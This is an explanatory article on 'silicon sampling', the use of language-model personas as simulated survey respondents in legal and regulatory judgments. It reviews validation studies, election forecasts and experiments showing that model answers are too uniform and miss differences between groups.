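# Language models as substitutes for survey respondents in legal and regulatory judgments

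## What simulated respondents are, and when the law asks what people think

Silicon sampling means having a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, answer a questionnaire many times and treating the answers as if a sample of people had given them. Each run of the model stands in for one person and is called a simulated respondent. Social scientists took up the method around 2023, mostly to imitate opinion surveys. Some legal scholars now propose it for courts and regulators, who often have to decide what an ordinary person would think, understand or do, and mostly do so without asking anyone.

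A federal judge in New York faced such a question in *Leonard v. PepsiCo* (1999), a case now widely taught in American contracts courses. PepsiCo had advertised a promotion in which customers collected points and exchanged them for merchandise. In the television commercial, a teenager shows off a T-shirt (75 points), a leather jacket (1,450) and sunglasses (175), then lands a Harrier fighter jet next to the bicycle rack at school. The jet is listed in a caption at 7,000,000 points. Customers could also buy points for ten cents each. John Leonard sent in fifteen points and a check for $700,008.50, and asked for the jet. PepsiCo refused, and Leonard sued.

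Judge Kimba Wood ruled for PepsiCo without a trial. Her opinion, which Mark (2024) reprints in *Contracts Class Simulation*, considered what a reasonable person would have understood the commercial to mean, rather than what PepsiCo had meant or Leonard had believed. The reasonable person is an imagined figure whose conduct or understanding courts use as a standard. Wood thought such a person would clearly not have seen the commercial as a serious offer, because the boy was an absurd pilot, no school would provide landing space for a student's jet, and $700,000 for an aircraft worth about $23 million was too good to be true.

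Leonard had asked for a jury that included members of the "Pepsi Generation", arguing that a federal judge comes from a narrow slice of society. Wood replied that courts commonly decide such questions themselves. She also refused his request for evidence on how other viewers had reacted, because reading the commercial as an offer would be no more reasonable if other people had done it too. PepsiCo had since raised the price in the commercial to 700,000,000 points and then added "(Just Kidding)". Leonard argued that these changes showed the first version could mislead, but Wood thought the company might only have feared frivolous lawsuits. A poll of viewers could not have won the case, since she also held that advertisements are not ordinarily offers and that no signed writing existed. But her own view of how the public would see the commercial was the only one on record from outside the dispute.

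### Legal questions that turn on lay judgment

Similar questions arise in many areas of American law. In negligence cases, which concern harm done through carelessness, a court compares the defendant's conduct with the care a reasonable person would have taken. When a seller has lied, a court may have to decide whether the buyer still consented, and ordinary people have views on which lies undo consent. In contract disputes, a court may ask how a customer would read a term. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) covers these three areas and is the fullest proposal so far for using simulated respondents in law.

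The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, considers how an advertising claim would strike a reasonable consumer. Under its 1983 policy statement, it judges an advertisement aimed at children, the elderly or the terminally ill from the perspective of a reasonable member of that group. A regulator who drafts a disclosure, such as a notice of fees, wants to know whether readers will understand it. Trademark disputes depend on whether buyers are likely to confuse one company's goods with another's. *The Use of Surveys in Lanham Act Cases* (Giri and Herscovici, 2023) describes a case in which Adidas alleged that shoppers would mistake a Skechers shoe for its own Stan Smith. The Lanham Act is the federal statute on trademarks and false advertising.

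The law also asks about the ordinary meaning of a legal text, which is what its words mean to an ordinary speaker of the language. During argument in *Facebook v. Duguid*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2021, Chief Justice John Roberts suggested that the most useful way to settle such a question might be to "take a poll of 100 ordinary speakers of English".

Scholars disagree about whether reasonableness is an empirical matter, but a judge who thinks it is will rarely have a poll to consult. Arbel cites a 2004 federal notice that estimated the cost of each government survey at $65,000, and agencies need approval before they run one. Litigants can hire a mock jury, a group of paid strangers who hear a rehearsal of the case, for between a few thousand dollars and about $60,000. Juries bring community standards into court, but most disputes never reach a jury, jury selection skews who serves,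 and jurors hear only what the opposing sides choose to show them.

Many cases end even earlier. The law firm Perkins Coie's *Notable Ruling Reasonable Consumers Not Misled Diet Soft Drinks* lists three suits over the word "diet" whose dismissal a federal appeals court upheld in 2019. In such cases the judge has to rely on their own sense of the language. Arbel cites work by the legal scholar Lawrence Solan and two coauthors on false consensus bias, the tendency to assume that other people read a text the way one does.

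### How researchers make a simulated respondent

A study from Singapore, *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (Lam, Voo and Ma, 2026), shows the usual procedure. The researchers tried to use OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to imitate 2,012 people who had taken part in the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and morals. They began each prompt with a passage adapted from the human interviewers' script. They then added a persona prompt, which told the model to answer as a person with stated traits. They filled in its fourteen slots, including age, education, religion, ethnicity and job, from one real respondent's record. Finally, they added the survey question, its permitted answers and an example showing the reply format.

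Persona prompts can be much more detailed. One of Arbel's describes Mary Alvarez, a married 61-year-old Hispanic woman without children who leans Democrat, finished high school, owns a home, has a job and belongs to a mainline Protestant church. It gives her an IQ of 102 and a warm, steady temperament, and tells the model to answer from then on with her knowledge, values and beliefs. The prompt also includes a guess, based on her circumstances, that she "likely" holds traditional values with a progressive touch, so it may introduce a stereotype before the model reaches the question.

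The researchers then send the prompt in a fresh session, with no record of earlier exchanges. Arbel emphasizes this because a model given two versions of an accident in one session could infer the experimenter's aim and adjust its answers to fit. Researchers use a separate session for each answer and choose the version at random, so one answer can't influence another. Fresh sessions don't remove what the model memorized in training, however. A model asked about *Leonard v. PepsiCo* can reproduce the ruling, so Arbel uses scenarios that are unlikely to have appeared in its training data and looks at how answers change between versions.

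A language model computes a score for each possible next piece of text, software converts the scores into probabilities, and the answer is drawn at random using those probabilities. If option *k* has score *z<sub>k</sub>*, its probability is exp(*z<sub>k</sub>*/*T*) divided by the sum of the same expression over all the options, where *T* is a setting called temperature. Suppose that at *T* = 1 a persona has an 80 percent chance of answering "agree" and a 20 percent chance of answering "disagree". At *T* = 0.5 the chances become about 94 and 6 percent, and near zero the model picks "agree" almost every time. Some of the disagreement within a simulated sample therefore comes from the temperature the researcher chooses, and the rest from differences between the personas.

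Finally, the researchers discard replies in the wrong format and count the rest, as they would with questionnaires. Lam and colleagues drew thirty simulated respondents for each real one, at temperature 1, for a total of 60,360. This cost about $604 when they asked the questions in small batches, each in a fresh session, and about $302 when they put the whole questionnaire into one prompt.

Samples that large can mislead. On whether immigrants fill important job vacancies, scored from 0 for disagreement to 2 for agreement, the people in the survey averaged 1.24, while the simulated respondents averaged 2.00 under either method. Running the model more times gives a more precise estimate of its own average but doesn't bring that average closer to the public's.

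While silicon sampling simulates a population, a digital twin simulates one individual, using that person's data, such as earlier survey answers or an interview. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes a project that made twins of more than 1,000 people from interview transcripts. On questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll, the twins predicted people's answers 85 percent as accurately as the same people repeated their own earlier answers. The two methods can overlap. Lam and colleagues used the traits of real people to get a realistic mix of personas, and other researchers have pooled the answers of many twins to predict what a whole city will say.

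### Five ways to match a human sample

Researchers judge a simulated sample by comparing it with a human baseline, the answers that real people gave to the same questions. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a review of such checks, lists studies that each compared a different selection of averages, variance, links between answers, gaps between groups, and the direction and size of experimental effects. D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026) argue in *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* that agreement on one property does not imply agreement on another, and that the property to check depends on what the sample is for. They also score whether each simulated respondent gives the same answer as the real person whose profile it carries. Courts will seldom need that test, because their standards concern a public rather than a named individual.

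An invented survey shows how the results can differ. A fruit drink has a picture of fresh oranges on its label but contains little juice. Respondents say whether they think the drink is mostly juice, whether the picture would lead them to buy it, and how healthy it seems on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who think it is mostly juice count as misled. A second, randomly chosen group sees the label without the picture. In both samples, 30 percent say the picture would lead them to buy the drink.

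| What to compare | People | Simulated sample |
|---|---|---|
| Level: share misled by the label | 30% | 30% |
| Spread: standard deviation of the health rating | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Group difference: share misled among under-25s, minus the share among everyone else | 20 points | 2 points |
| Combination of answers: share both misled and moved to buy | 24% | 9% |
| Treatment effect: share misled with the picture, minus the share misled without it | 12 points | 25 points |

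An expert who checked only the top row would call the simulation perfect.

**Level** is the size of an answer, such as a mean rating or the share of people misled. Trademark surveys need it because they report what portion of buyers mistake one mark for another. A few points can decide a case. Giri and Herscovici recount that when Apple sued Samsung over the look of its products, Apple argued that recognition by 65 percent of consumers made a design famous, while Samsung argued for 75 percent. A ten-point survey error would have been as large as the gap between those thresholds. The level must also be measured among the right people. A survey on whether buyers mistake a Skechers shoe for an Adidas one has to question Skechers customers, so the personas would have to describe them. The Chief Justice's poll could tolerate more error if a court only wanted to know which of two meanings most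 people choose.

Matching the average human answer on one topic is weak evidence that a model will match it on another. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues had four models answer a European survey on artificial intelligence, using the profiles of more than 10,000 real respondents. On general attitudes, GPT-4.1 mini came within 0.02 of the human average on a scale from 1 to 4. On specific uses at work, such as monitoring staff, all four models were more negative than the human respondents, by 0.26 to 0.69.

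**Spread** is how much respondents differ from one another. It is usually measured by the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of an answer from the average. Spread matters at the step where Leonard lost. A judge may decide a contract case without a trial if the words and actions are so clear that reasonable people could not differ over their meaning, and a simulated sample with too little spread will make a contested question look settled. Simulated samples commonly have too little spread. In the Singapore study, the simulated answers had on average about 24 percent of the human standard deviation, and on eight of 27 questions every simulated respondent gave the same answer. One of those eight asked whether it can be justifiable to claim government benefits without being entitled to them, and the real Singaporeans differed a good deal on it. More spread is not always better,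 though. Grok 4.1 Fast, one of the models in the European study, varied a third more than people did in its general attitudes and still got their average wrong.

**Group differences** are gaps in level between groups of people, such as the young and the old. They matter when an advertisement has a particular audience, as the Trade Commission recognizes in its policy and Leonard argued. The regulator ultimately needs the level within that audience. In the table, a regulator concerned with under-25s would get roughly the population's average and miss that young people are misled far more often.

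Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, tested this on residents of Baltimore and the surrounding county. They built a digital twin of each of 1,271 people from a demographic profile and answers to 258 questions in a 2025 survey. They then had GPT-4.1 answer 22 questions new to the 2026 survey, and registered the predictions before the interviews began, so the model could not have seen the results. They ordered the questions by the gap between two groups' answers and compared the predicted and actual orders using rank correlation, which is 1 when the orders match and about 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.88 for city and county residents and 0.68 for Black and White residents. It was only 0.08 for conservatives and liberals, but these groups differed so little on the questions, which were mostly about local life,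 that even two random halves of the human sample correlated at only 0.35.

The same twins matched the average answers well, with a correlation of 0.71 for their order and a typical error of 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. They scored only 0.31 on the spread of answers, below the threshold Bafna and colleagues had set in advance.

**Combinations of answers within one respondent** matter when a legal claim has several parts that must all be true of the same person. A company that seeks damages for a rival's false advertising may have to show that customers relied on the advertisement and that the false claim affected their decision to buy. Separate totals are not enough to establish that both are true of the same customers. If 30 percent of people are misled and 30 percent are moved to buy, the share who are both could be anything from zero to 30 percent. If the two answers are unrelated, it will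 be 9 percent, the simulated figure in the table.

The simplest artificial sample in *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) uses no language model and draws each answer separately from the real human answers to that question. Of all the paper's artificial samples, it reproduces the distribution of answers to individual questions best and the correlations between answers worst. Silicon samples also have some trouble reproducing correlations. Lam and colleagues measured how strongly the answers to each pair of immigration questions were correlated. The simulated pattern correlated with the human one at 0.28 when they split the questionnaire into batches and at 0.42 when they sent it whole, even though the immigration questions shared a single prompt under both methods.

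**A treatment effect** is the change in answers when researchers alter one feature of a question or scenario at random, as with the picture of oranges. A simulation can get the effect right and the level badly wrong. A simulated sample in which 55 percent were misled with the picture and 43 percent without it would match the human effect of 12 points exactly, but would overstate the share of people misled by 25 points. A regulator could not use that sample to decide how many buyers a label deceives, but could still use it to choose between two drafts of a disclosure. Treatment effects also show what moves people's judgments of negligence or consent, for example whether they blame a defendant more for skipping a precaution that most others take. Whether a particular defendant was negligent, or a particular buyer consented, is a question of level.

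Arbel's proposal relies on treatment effects, mainly their direction. Arbel counts a model as aligned with people if its answers shift the same way as theirs when the scenario changes, and finds that models are better at identifying which factors matter to people than how much each one matters. Arbel also suggests that Judge Wood might have been less sure that teenagers would see the jet as a joke if she had run a silicon study in chambers. But for that she needed to know the share of young viewers who took the offer seriously, which is a level rather than a treatment effect.

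## Comparisons with opinion polls and election results

Opinion polls are convenient for testing silicon sampling because the human answers already exist. Elections are a stricter test because a forecast issued before the vote can't draw on the result, and the count doesn't depend on what people are willing to tell an interviewer.

### The first studies

Lisa Argyle and colleagues proposed silicon sampling in 2023. They turned the records of thousands of people in the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of US voters, into short descriptions that included race, gender, age, ideology and party. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, then predicted each person's vote. According to the overview *Synthetic respondents*, predicted and actual votes correlated at 0.90 to 0.94 across three election years, but the method failed for independents. That failure is more informative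 than the high correlations, because GPT-3 had the party in its prompt and most people who identify with a party vote for it. Party also predicts votes better than most traits predict how someone will read a label or a contract clause.

In the same year, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues compared the answers of several models with the public's on 1,498 questions from Pew surveys in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*. They measured the mismatch with the Wasserstein distance, which is the share of answers that would have to change multiplied by how far they would have to move along the scale. If every simulated respondent answers "somewhat agree" but real people split evenly between that and "strongly agree", half the answers have to move one step, and the distance is 0.5. According to the overview *AI-generated survey data*, every demographic group of real people was more representative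 of the public than any of the models. Training on human feedback, which developers commonly use to teach a model to follow instructions and behave as they want, made the match worse.

Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, gave ChatGPT personas based on respondents to the 2016 and 2020 election surveys. They asked how warmly each persona felt toward various groups, and the answers varied far less than those of the real respondents. They also ran regressions, which estimate how much an answer shifts with one trait, such as age, while the other traits stay the same. *AI-generated survey data* lists 48 percent of these estimates as wrong, and many of those pointed in the opposite direction from the human data. The same prompt also produced different results three months later.

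Newer models seem to be more stable. *Consistently Wrong*, a post on the research blog CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break (2026), describes a study in which Steffen Jahn and three coauthors repeated a survey on plant-based meat in three weekly waves. They collected three samples of real people and generated 21 artificial ones with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. The artificial samples had become surprisingly good at reproducing one another over time, but were less good at reproducing the human answers. If an expert witness ran a simulation twice and got the same result, that would therefore show that the model was stable without showing whether it was accurate.

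### Pew's test of digital twins

The Pew Research Center, a US polling organization, published *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith et al., 2026) on September 30, 2026. Smith and colleagues had language models answer survey questions as digital twins, each defined by a set of profile variables, and compared the results with high-quality polls. They concluded that the twins did "a poor job" of estimating the public mood. The errors were especially large for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

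According to the report's chapter on overall accuracy, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, the twins also tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups, and they misrepresented some answers as nearly universal.

A single cause could produce both of these errors. Suppose that 60 percent of Democrats and 40 percent of Republicans favor a rule, and that a twin almost always gives whichever answer is more common in its party. The twins might then show 95 percent of Democrats and 5 percent of Republicans in favor, turning a 20-point gap into a 90-point one. If instead 65 percent of one party and 60 percent of the other favored the rule, nearly every twin would favor it, and the results would leave out the views of more than a third of the public. In a legal case, the first error could make an advertisement appear to mislead only one group, and the second could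 persuade a judge that there was nothing for a jury to decide.

Pew Research Center (2026) has an interest in the outcome, since it has told its readers that "real people, not machines, answer our surveys" and that it doesn't use AI to model public opinion. But Smith and colleagues published their prompts and the full list of profile variables, so other researchers can check whether a better prompt would have made the twins more accurate. Work by a university researcher who doesn't sell polls also supports the Center's findings on groups.

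### Answers on behalf of a group

Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, used persona prompts to have three leading models answer for groups defined by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment. The human baseline came from ten high-quality surveys in the United States and Canada, on subjects from health and crime to technology and values. The models were less accurate than a crude rule that gives every group the average answer of the whole survey.

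A model can do worse than that rule even when it correctly identifies which group is higher, because it also has to get the size of the gap roughly right. In an invented example, 44 percent of graduates and 36 percent of other people agree with a statement, and 40 percent agree overall. The crude rule uses the overall figure for both groups, so it misses each by 4 points. A model that estimates 52 percent for graduates and 30 percent for the rest has the direction right but misses by 8 and 6 points.

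This bears directly on the Federal Trade Commission's policy of judging some advertisements from the perspective of the group they target. A regulator who had a survey of the general public, but no figures for the elderly, would on Ratto's evidence usually do better to use the public's average than to ask a model to answer as an elderly person. (The average in that comparison comes from real people, so the regulator would still need a survey.)

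Ratto also found the models less accurate for racial and ethnic minorities and for people with less education, lower incomes or no work. On questions about lived experience, such as access to services, the models' answers did not show the real differences between groups. An agency might well want to know, for instance, whether poorer customers have more trouble cancelling a subscription, and a simulated sample could show no difference where one exists.

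Pew found that digital twins exaggerated differences between groups, while other tests have found the reverse. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Verasight, which sells surveys of real people, reports that a system called THESEUS pulled every party's answers toward an even split. Verasight measured an average error of 6.6 points for the whole sample, but 13.8 for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents.

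The estimate for the whole sample can be much more accurate than the estimate for any party because opposite errors cancel. Suppose the parties are the same size, and 90 percent of Democrats and 10 percent of Republicans support a policy, so overall support is 50 percent. If the twins' figures are 76 and 24 percent, their overall figure is also 50 percent, although they are off by 14 points for each party.

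The disagreement over direction probably comes partly from the choice of questions. Ratto found that models compressed group differences on some topics and exaggerated them on others, and that they rarely reproduced which groups differed most. Different models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question. Because the errors vary in direction, a researcher can't correct them by shrinking or stretching every gap by a fixed amount, and needs human answers on the topic at hand to know which correction to make.

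### New questions, "don't know" and the choice of model

Smith and colleagues also examined topical questions, how the twins expressed certainty and factual knowledge, and how results varied by model. Verasight has published error figures relevant to each.

Verasight's first test began with a poll of 1,500 American adults in June 2025. The company then gave several models each respondent's demographic and political details and had them answer the same questions. The models' results on President Trump's approval and the congressional vote differed from the public's answers by 4 to 23 points, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people, unlike synthetic sampling* (2025). The average error for the main demographic groups was about 8 points. The error for Black respondents reached 15 points on disapproval of Trump, in line with Pew's finding on Black adults.

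The best model in that test almost never answered "don't know", though about 3 percent of people did. That difference matters little in a poll on a famous president, but it could matter more in a survey on an obscure contract term, which many people may not understand. A simulated respondent that picks a meaning anyway makes the term look clearer than it is and adds to the count for one side of the case.

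Tests on familiar questions also overstate the method's accuracy. Verasight found that THESEUS came within 2.1 points of a real poll on Trump's approval and within 1.8 on the congressional vote, but its error rose to as much as 12.8 points on newer or lower-profile questions. Models learn from text that includes many news reports and earlier polls on presidential approval, so a model can come close by repeating a well-known number. Most legal questions will resemble the newer or lower-profile ones in this test, because hardly anyone has published polls on matters such as how people read a particular fee notice.

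Simulated answers to consumer surveys can contain large errors. Morris and Leff, in *Synthetic Sampling Report for Market Research*, compared simulated answers about awareness, use and demand for products with a nationally representative survey, and found an average error of 19.8 points. The simulated sample had far too many heavy coffee drinkers and buyers of the brands studied, and it inflated the results for well-known brands in particular. This is a problem for trademark cases, in which the parties may argue over how many consumers recognize a design. An error of 19.8 points is nearly twice the gap between the thresholds that Apple and Samsung proposed.

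Verasight found that newer models, combinations of several models and live news did not improve the simulated answers, and that some of them made the answers worse. Raising the number of simulated respondents from 500 to 5,000 lowered the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. In a random sample of people, ten times as many respondents would cut the error due to chance by about two thirds, so chance evidently accounted for little of the error here.

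### Outside the United States

Most of this evidence is American, as Lam and colleagues point out in their study of Singapore. Singapore differs from the countries in most earlier tests in its languages, ethnic groups and religions, so a method that works on Americans may not work there. They cite an earlier study by Tan and colleagues, which found silicon sampling more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian personas, and much less accurate for Malay respondents aged 35 to 44. Resemblance to the American majority therefore doesn't fully explain which groups were simulated more accurately. Three of the four traits are at least common in the text or populations a model would be expected to reflect, but the study doesn't establish why accuracy differed.

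The human interviews in Lam and colleagues' own test took place between 2017 and 2022, but the model, GPT-5.4, dates from 2026, so part of the mismatch they found may reflect real changes in opinion.

There are only a few such studies, including the European one by D'Ecclesiis and colleagues, so a Singaporean or European court would have less evidence to rely on than an American court, and no reason to expect smaller errors.

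Lam and colleagues also tested whether the simulated answers were related to one another in the same way as real people's answers. They plotted every possible answer as a point on a map, placing two answers close together if the same respondents tended to choose both. They made one map from the human data and another from the simulated data, aligned the two as closely as possible, and measured the remaining differences. The simulated sample had matched many of the averages moderately well, but its map looked little like the human one.

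### Real people without a simulated counterpart

Suppose a regulator tests a draft fee notice with four questions about its contents. Half of the real respondents study the notice and get all four right, while the other half skip it and get all four wrong, so each question has 50 percent correct answers. A simulated sample would produce the same four totals if every respondent had an even chance on each question, independently of the other questions. But only one simulated respondent in sixteen would get everything right, and one in sixteen everything wrong. The remaining 87.5 percent would have a mix of right and wrong answers, which no real respondent had. A regulator relying on the simulation would conclude that the notice was somewhat confusing throughout and start rewriting sentences, even though the problem was that half the public never read it.

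Checking the correlations between pairs of answers would catch this example, but it could miss patterns that appear only when three or more answers are considered together. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, therefore compare whole respondents. Their measure, the respondent coverage gap, is how far real people are from the most similar person in the simulated sample.

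The calculation starts with the distance between two respondents. On a multiple-choice question, the distance is 0 if they give the same answer and 1 if they don't. On a rating scale, it is the gap between their ratings divided by the length of the scale. Averaging these distances over the questions both respondents answered gives a number between 0 and 1.

For each real person, Kumagae and Kaneko find the nearest simulated respondent and record the distance. They then take the 95th percentile of these distances, the value that 95 percent of real people fall within. (With the maximum, a single eccentric could decide the result.) Finally, they divide by the same quantity calculated among the real people alone, using each person's distance to the nearest other real person:

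RCG = *d*<sub>95</sub>(human → simulated) / *d*<sub>95</sub>(human → human)

If 95 percent of people have a simulated counterpart within a distance of 0.30 and a human one within 0.24, the ratio is 1.25. A ratio of 1 means the simulated sample covers the public as well as a second human sample would. A higher ratio means some real people have no close counterpart in the simulated sample.

Kumagae and Kaneko also run the calculation in the other direction, from each simulated respondent to the nearest real person, which separates two kinds of failure. This second ratio is above 1 when a sample contains simulated respondents with combinations of answers that hardly any human gives. It falls below 1 when a sample contains only typical respondents, because they all resemble someone real, even though real people with less common views still have no counterpart in the sample.

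Kumagae and Kaneko tested six models on 100 questions from the US part of the World Values Survey and 100 from the 2024 American National Election Studies. They grouped the real respondents by combinations of traits, such as women in their thirties, and generated 100 simulated respondents for each combination. The models answered one question at a time and saw up to three of the same simulated respondent's earlier answers, which gave them some chance to stay consistent. For comparison, the researchers also generated respondents using conventional statistical methods fitted to the human data. The simplest method drew each answer separately from the human answers to that question. A more elaborate method, a copula, also reproduced the correlation between each pair of answers.

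| Source of the artificial respondents | Coverage gap, World Values Survey | Coverage gap, election study |
|---|---|---|
| Six language models | 1.20 to 1.28 | 1.28 to 1.37 |
| The same models, after correcting the totals for each question | 1.13 to 1.15 | 1.18 to 1.23 |
| Separate draws from the human answers | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Copula | 1.04 | 1.09 |

All six models did worse than the separate draws, which ignore whether one person's answers fit together. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, since the statistical methods had access to the people whose answers they had to match. The second row of the table shows the results after Kumagae and Kaneko gave the models part of that advantage by correcting the totals for every question. The models then did better than the separate draws but still much worse than the copula, because correcting the totals did not give the simulated people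 the right combinations of answers.

The models failed in different ways. Llama-3.3-70B mostly produced typical people on the values survey, with a ratio of 0.72 in the reverse direction, while Qwen3.5-9B produced unusual people on the election study, with a ratio of 1.21. These were fairly small models, and the two commercial ones ran with as little reasoning as their settings allowed. With larger models, more reasoning or a full record of earlier answers, some results matched or beat the separate draws, but Kumagae and Kaneko found no setting that beat the copula. They didn't test the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

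Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, compared many more models (28) with the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 attitude questions. Among other things, they measured how much of the variation in all the answers a single underlying dimension could explain. They also found that the simulated answers were related to one another differently from the human ones.

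The coverage gap matters to a regulator who wants to find the minority of customers for whom a notice doesn't work at all, but a court can ignore it if it only wants to know which of two meanings most people give a word.

### The 2026 elections

In most tests so far, the model's training data may have included the human surveys or news stories about them. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* avoided this by forecasting 14 competitive Senate races five weeks before the vote.

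Verasight started from a table of 21 million combinations of traits, adjusted to fit the 2024 election result and Pew's 2026 figures on party identification. It drew 1,000 personas per state from the table and used GPT-6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, to estimate the probability that each persona would vote for each candidate. The forecasts thus depended on a good deal of human data, including surveys.

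It then compared the forecasts, and polling averages from the same day, with the margin between the two main candidates in early returns. The root-mean-square error is the square root of the average squared miss, so it weights large misses more heavily than small ones.

| | Simulated voters | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error in the margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean toward Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
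| Winners called correctly, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

A miss of 8.3 points in the margin is about 4 points in each candidate's share of the vote. The average squared error equals the square of the average lean plus the variance of the misses around it. Without their average lean, the simulated voters would have missed by about 6 points and the polls by about 5. Most of the difference between them therefore came from an error shared across states, which might have a single cause. One possible cause is the adjustment to the 2024 result, which would keep the personas too close to that result if voters had since moved toward the Democrats.

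The result is weaker evidence against simulation than Verasight's headline answer, "No", might suggest. It covers only fourteen races, and the two methods differed by just one in the number of winners they predicted correctly. A polling average is also hard to beat, because the errors of separate polls partly cancel. A single poll, which is what a litigant would usually commission, might have done worse. On the other hand, Verasight calls elections "arguably a best-case scenario" for simulated voters.

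The results for groups help explain why. Verasight found that its personas mostly matched the direction of group differences in a CNN poll of voters, with a correlation of 0.79, but understated their size. The personas erred most for young voters, independents who leaned toward neither party, and people who hadn't voted in 2024. GPT-3 had also failed for independents. When the question is whether a label misleads or a seller took enough care, almost everyone is like those independents, because there is no party line from which the model can predict their likely answers.

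An academic forecast of the same year's House elections erred in the opposite direction. In *Polling Without People*, published in a journal of the American Political Science Association, Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026) tried to imitate the mental steps people take when answering a survey. They gave their personas invented biographies and memories of major events, then led them in stages through deciding whether to vote and for whom. Some personas formed a judgment from news stories, while others, chosen at random, saw no news. To produce national and district estimates from the answers, the researchers modeled how votes varied with traits and weighted each type of voter by its share of the population.

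The personas favored the Democrats by 18.7 points, compared with 8.7 in the polling average. Giving the personas more than demographic traits moved the estimate toward the Democrats, which Jonaitis and colleagues consider the right direction. Personas that read the news gave the Democrats a larger margin than those that didn't, though with a lot of uncertainty.

Jonaitis and colleagues measured their ten-point gap against polls rather than votes. If the House polls leaned Republican by as much as the Senate polls did, the gap from the actual vote would have been closer to six points. Even so, one team's simulated electorate was too Republican and the other's was too Democratic in the same election year. The teams used different methods, but a court given only one of the simulations could not have told from the answers which way it leaned.

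Both teams could compare their numbers with something, but a simulated answer to a legal question has no equivalent of an election result. Nobody counts how many viewers took PepsiCo's offer of a jet seriously, or how many customers understood a fee notice. The usual check is a survey of real people, which has its own problems. A Pew Research Center *Q&A* from 2026 warns of respondents who don't answer in good faith, and of people who use AI to fake survey answers on a large scale. A cheap online survey used as a human baseline may therefore already include some simulated respondents.

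## Experiments on why model answers bunch together and change with wording

Suppose a bank promises "no monthly fees", and 60 percent of customers think this rules out a charge for a low balance while 40 percent think it doesn't. A language model may have learned enough about how people read such promises to estimate that split correctly. But a researcher who uses silicon sampling asks for one reading per session. If the model gives the more common reading every time, the sample will split 100 to 0, and a judge would see only one reasonable meaning in the promise.

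Model answers tend to vary less than human ones, a pattern called homogeneity. One source is a large gap between the scores from which the software draws each answer. At temperature 1, two readings appear in a 60–40 ratio only if their scores differ by about 0.4. If the scores differ by 5, the less common reading appears in fewer than one session in a hundred, and running more sessions doesn't change that rate. Persona prompts help only if the readings divide people along the traits in the prompt.

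### Models that can describe a split but not reproduce it

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, seven target distributions. They called the model 200 times for each distribution and told it to give one answer per call, so that its answers over many calls would follow the target.

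| Target | What GPT-4o returned |
|---|---|
| Always 5 | 5 every time |
| A 70%, B 30% | A every time |
| 5 in 70%, 4 in 30% | 5 every time |
| 1 and 5 equally often, never 2, 3 or 4 | 1 every time |
| Three options at 50%, 30% and 20% | The first in 98% of calls |
| Five options at 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5% | The first every time |
| 1 to 5 equally often | One number in 94% of calls |

Only the first instruction worked, and it called for no variation. The others did affect the model's answers. It never gave a forbidden number, and the percentages for A and B determined which answer it gave, though they didn't make it vary the answer. When Jang and colleagues swapped the percentages, all 200 answers moved from A to B.

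Raising the temperature can't fix this. On the 70–30 target, the scores for A and B differed by 14.75, which made A about 2.5 million times as likely. A temperature of about 17 would restore the split, but OpenAI's interface allows at most 2. The target with five unequal options would need at least 56, so no single setting would work for both targets. Without any instruction about percentages, the gap between A and B was only 6.5, so asking for a mixture had made the answers more one-sided.

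The same model succeeded when it could give the whole distribution in one reply. Jang and colleagues measured error by total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change to match the target. Over a slightly different set of five targets, the average error was 0.52 when the model gave one answer per call, and 0.03 when it listed twenty answers at once or stated the percentages. The lists weren't random. They came out in nearly the same order each time, and the coin flips alternated between heads and tails, but the order doesn't matter to a researcher who only counts the answers.

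Telling the model to reason step by step barely helped. The most explicit instruction was to think of a random number between 0 and 1, then answer A if the number was below 0.7 and B otherwise. This procedure would work with random numbers, but on this target the model's numbers all fell between 0.23 and 0.65, so it answered A every time. On two other targets, its answers usually didn't match the number it had written down. When Jang and colleagues asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o gave 42 in 78 percent of calls. When told not to pick 42, it gave 37 in about half of calls.

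The researchers then tested real opinions, using 100 questions from Pew surveys and 100 personas. The simulated answers differed from the public's by 0.46 on average. Asking the model once for the distribution of American answers, without personas, reduced the error to 0.22. Repetition explains much of the difference. When the researchers ran each of 100 question-persona pairs fifty times, 57 produced the same answer every time. Giving the personas the traits of the people who had actually answered each question made no significant difference.

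An error of 0.22 is still large enough to turn a 60 percent majority on a yes-or-no question into a 38 percent minority. GPT-4o's training data may also have included reports of the results, since the Pew surveys were already a few years old. The advantage was smaller on questions with only two options, the format closest to many legal disputes. On eight such questions, describing the distribution cut the error of three small open models from 0.15–0.20 to 0.09–0.18.

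### What post-training contributes

Developers first train a language model to predict text, which produces a base model. They then use post-training, such as the training on human feedback that Santurkar and colleagues examined, to make it follow instructions. Developers of some open models release both versions, so outsiders can compare them.

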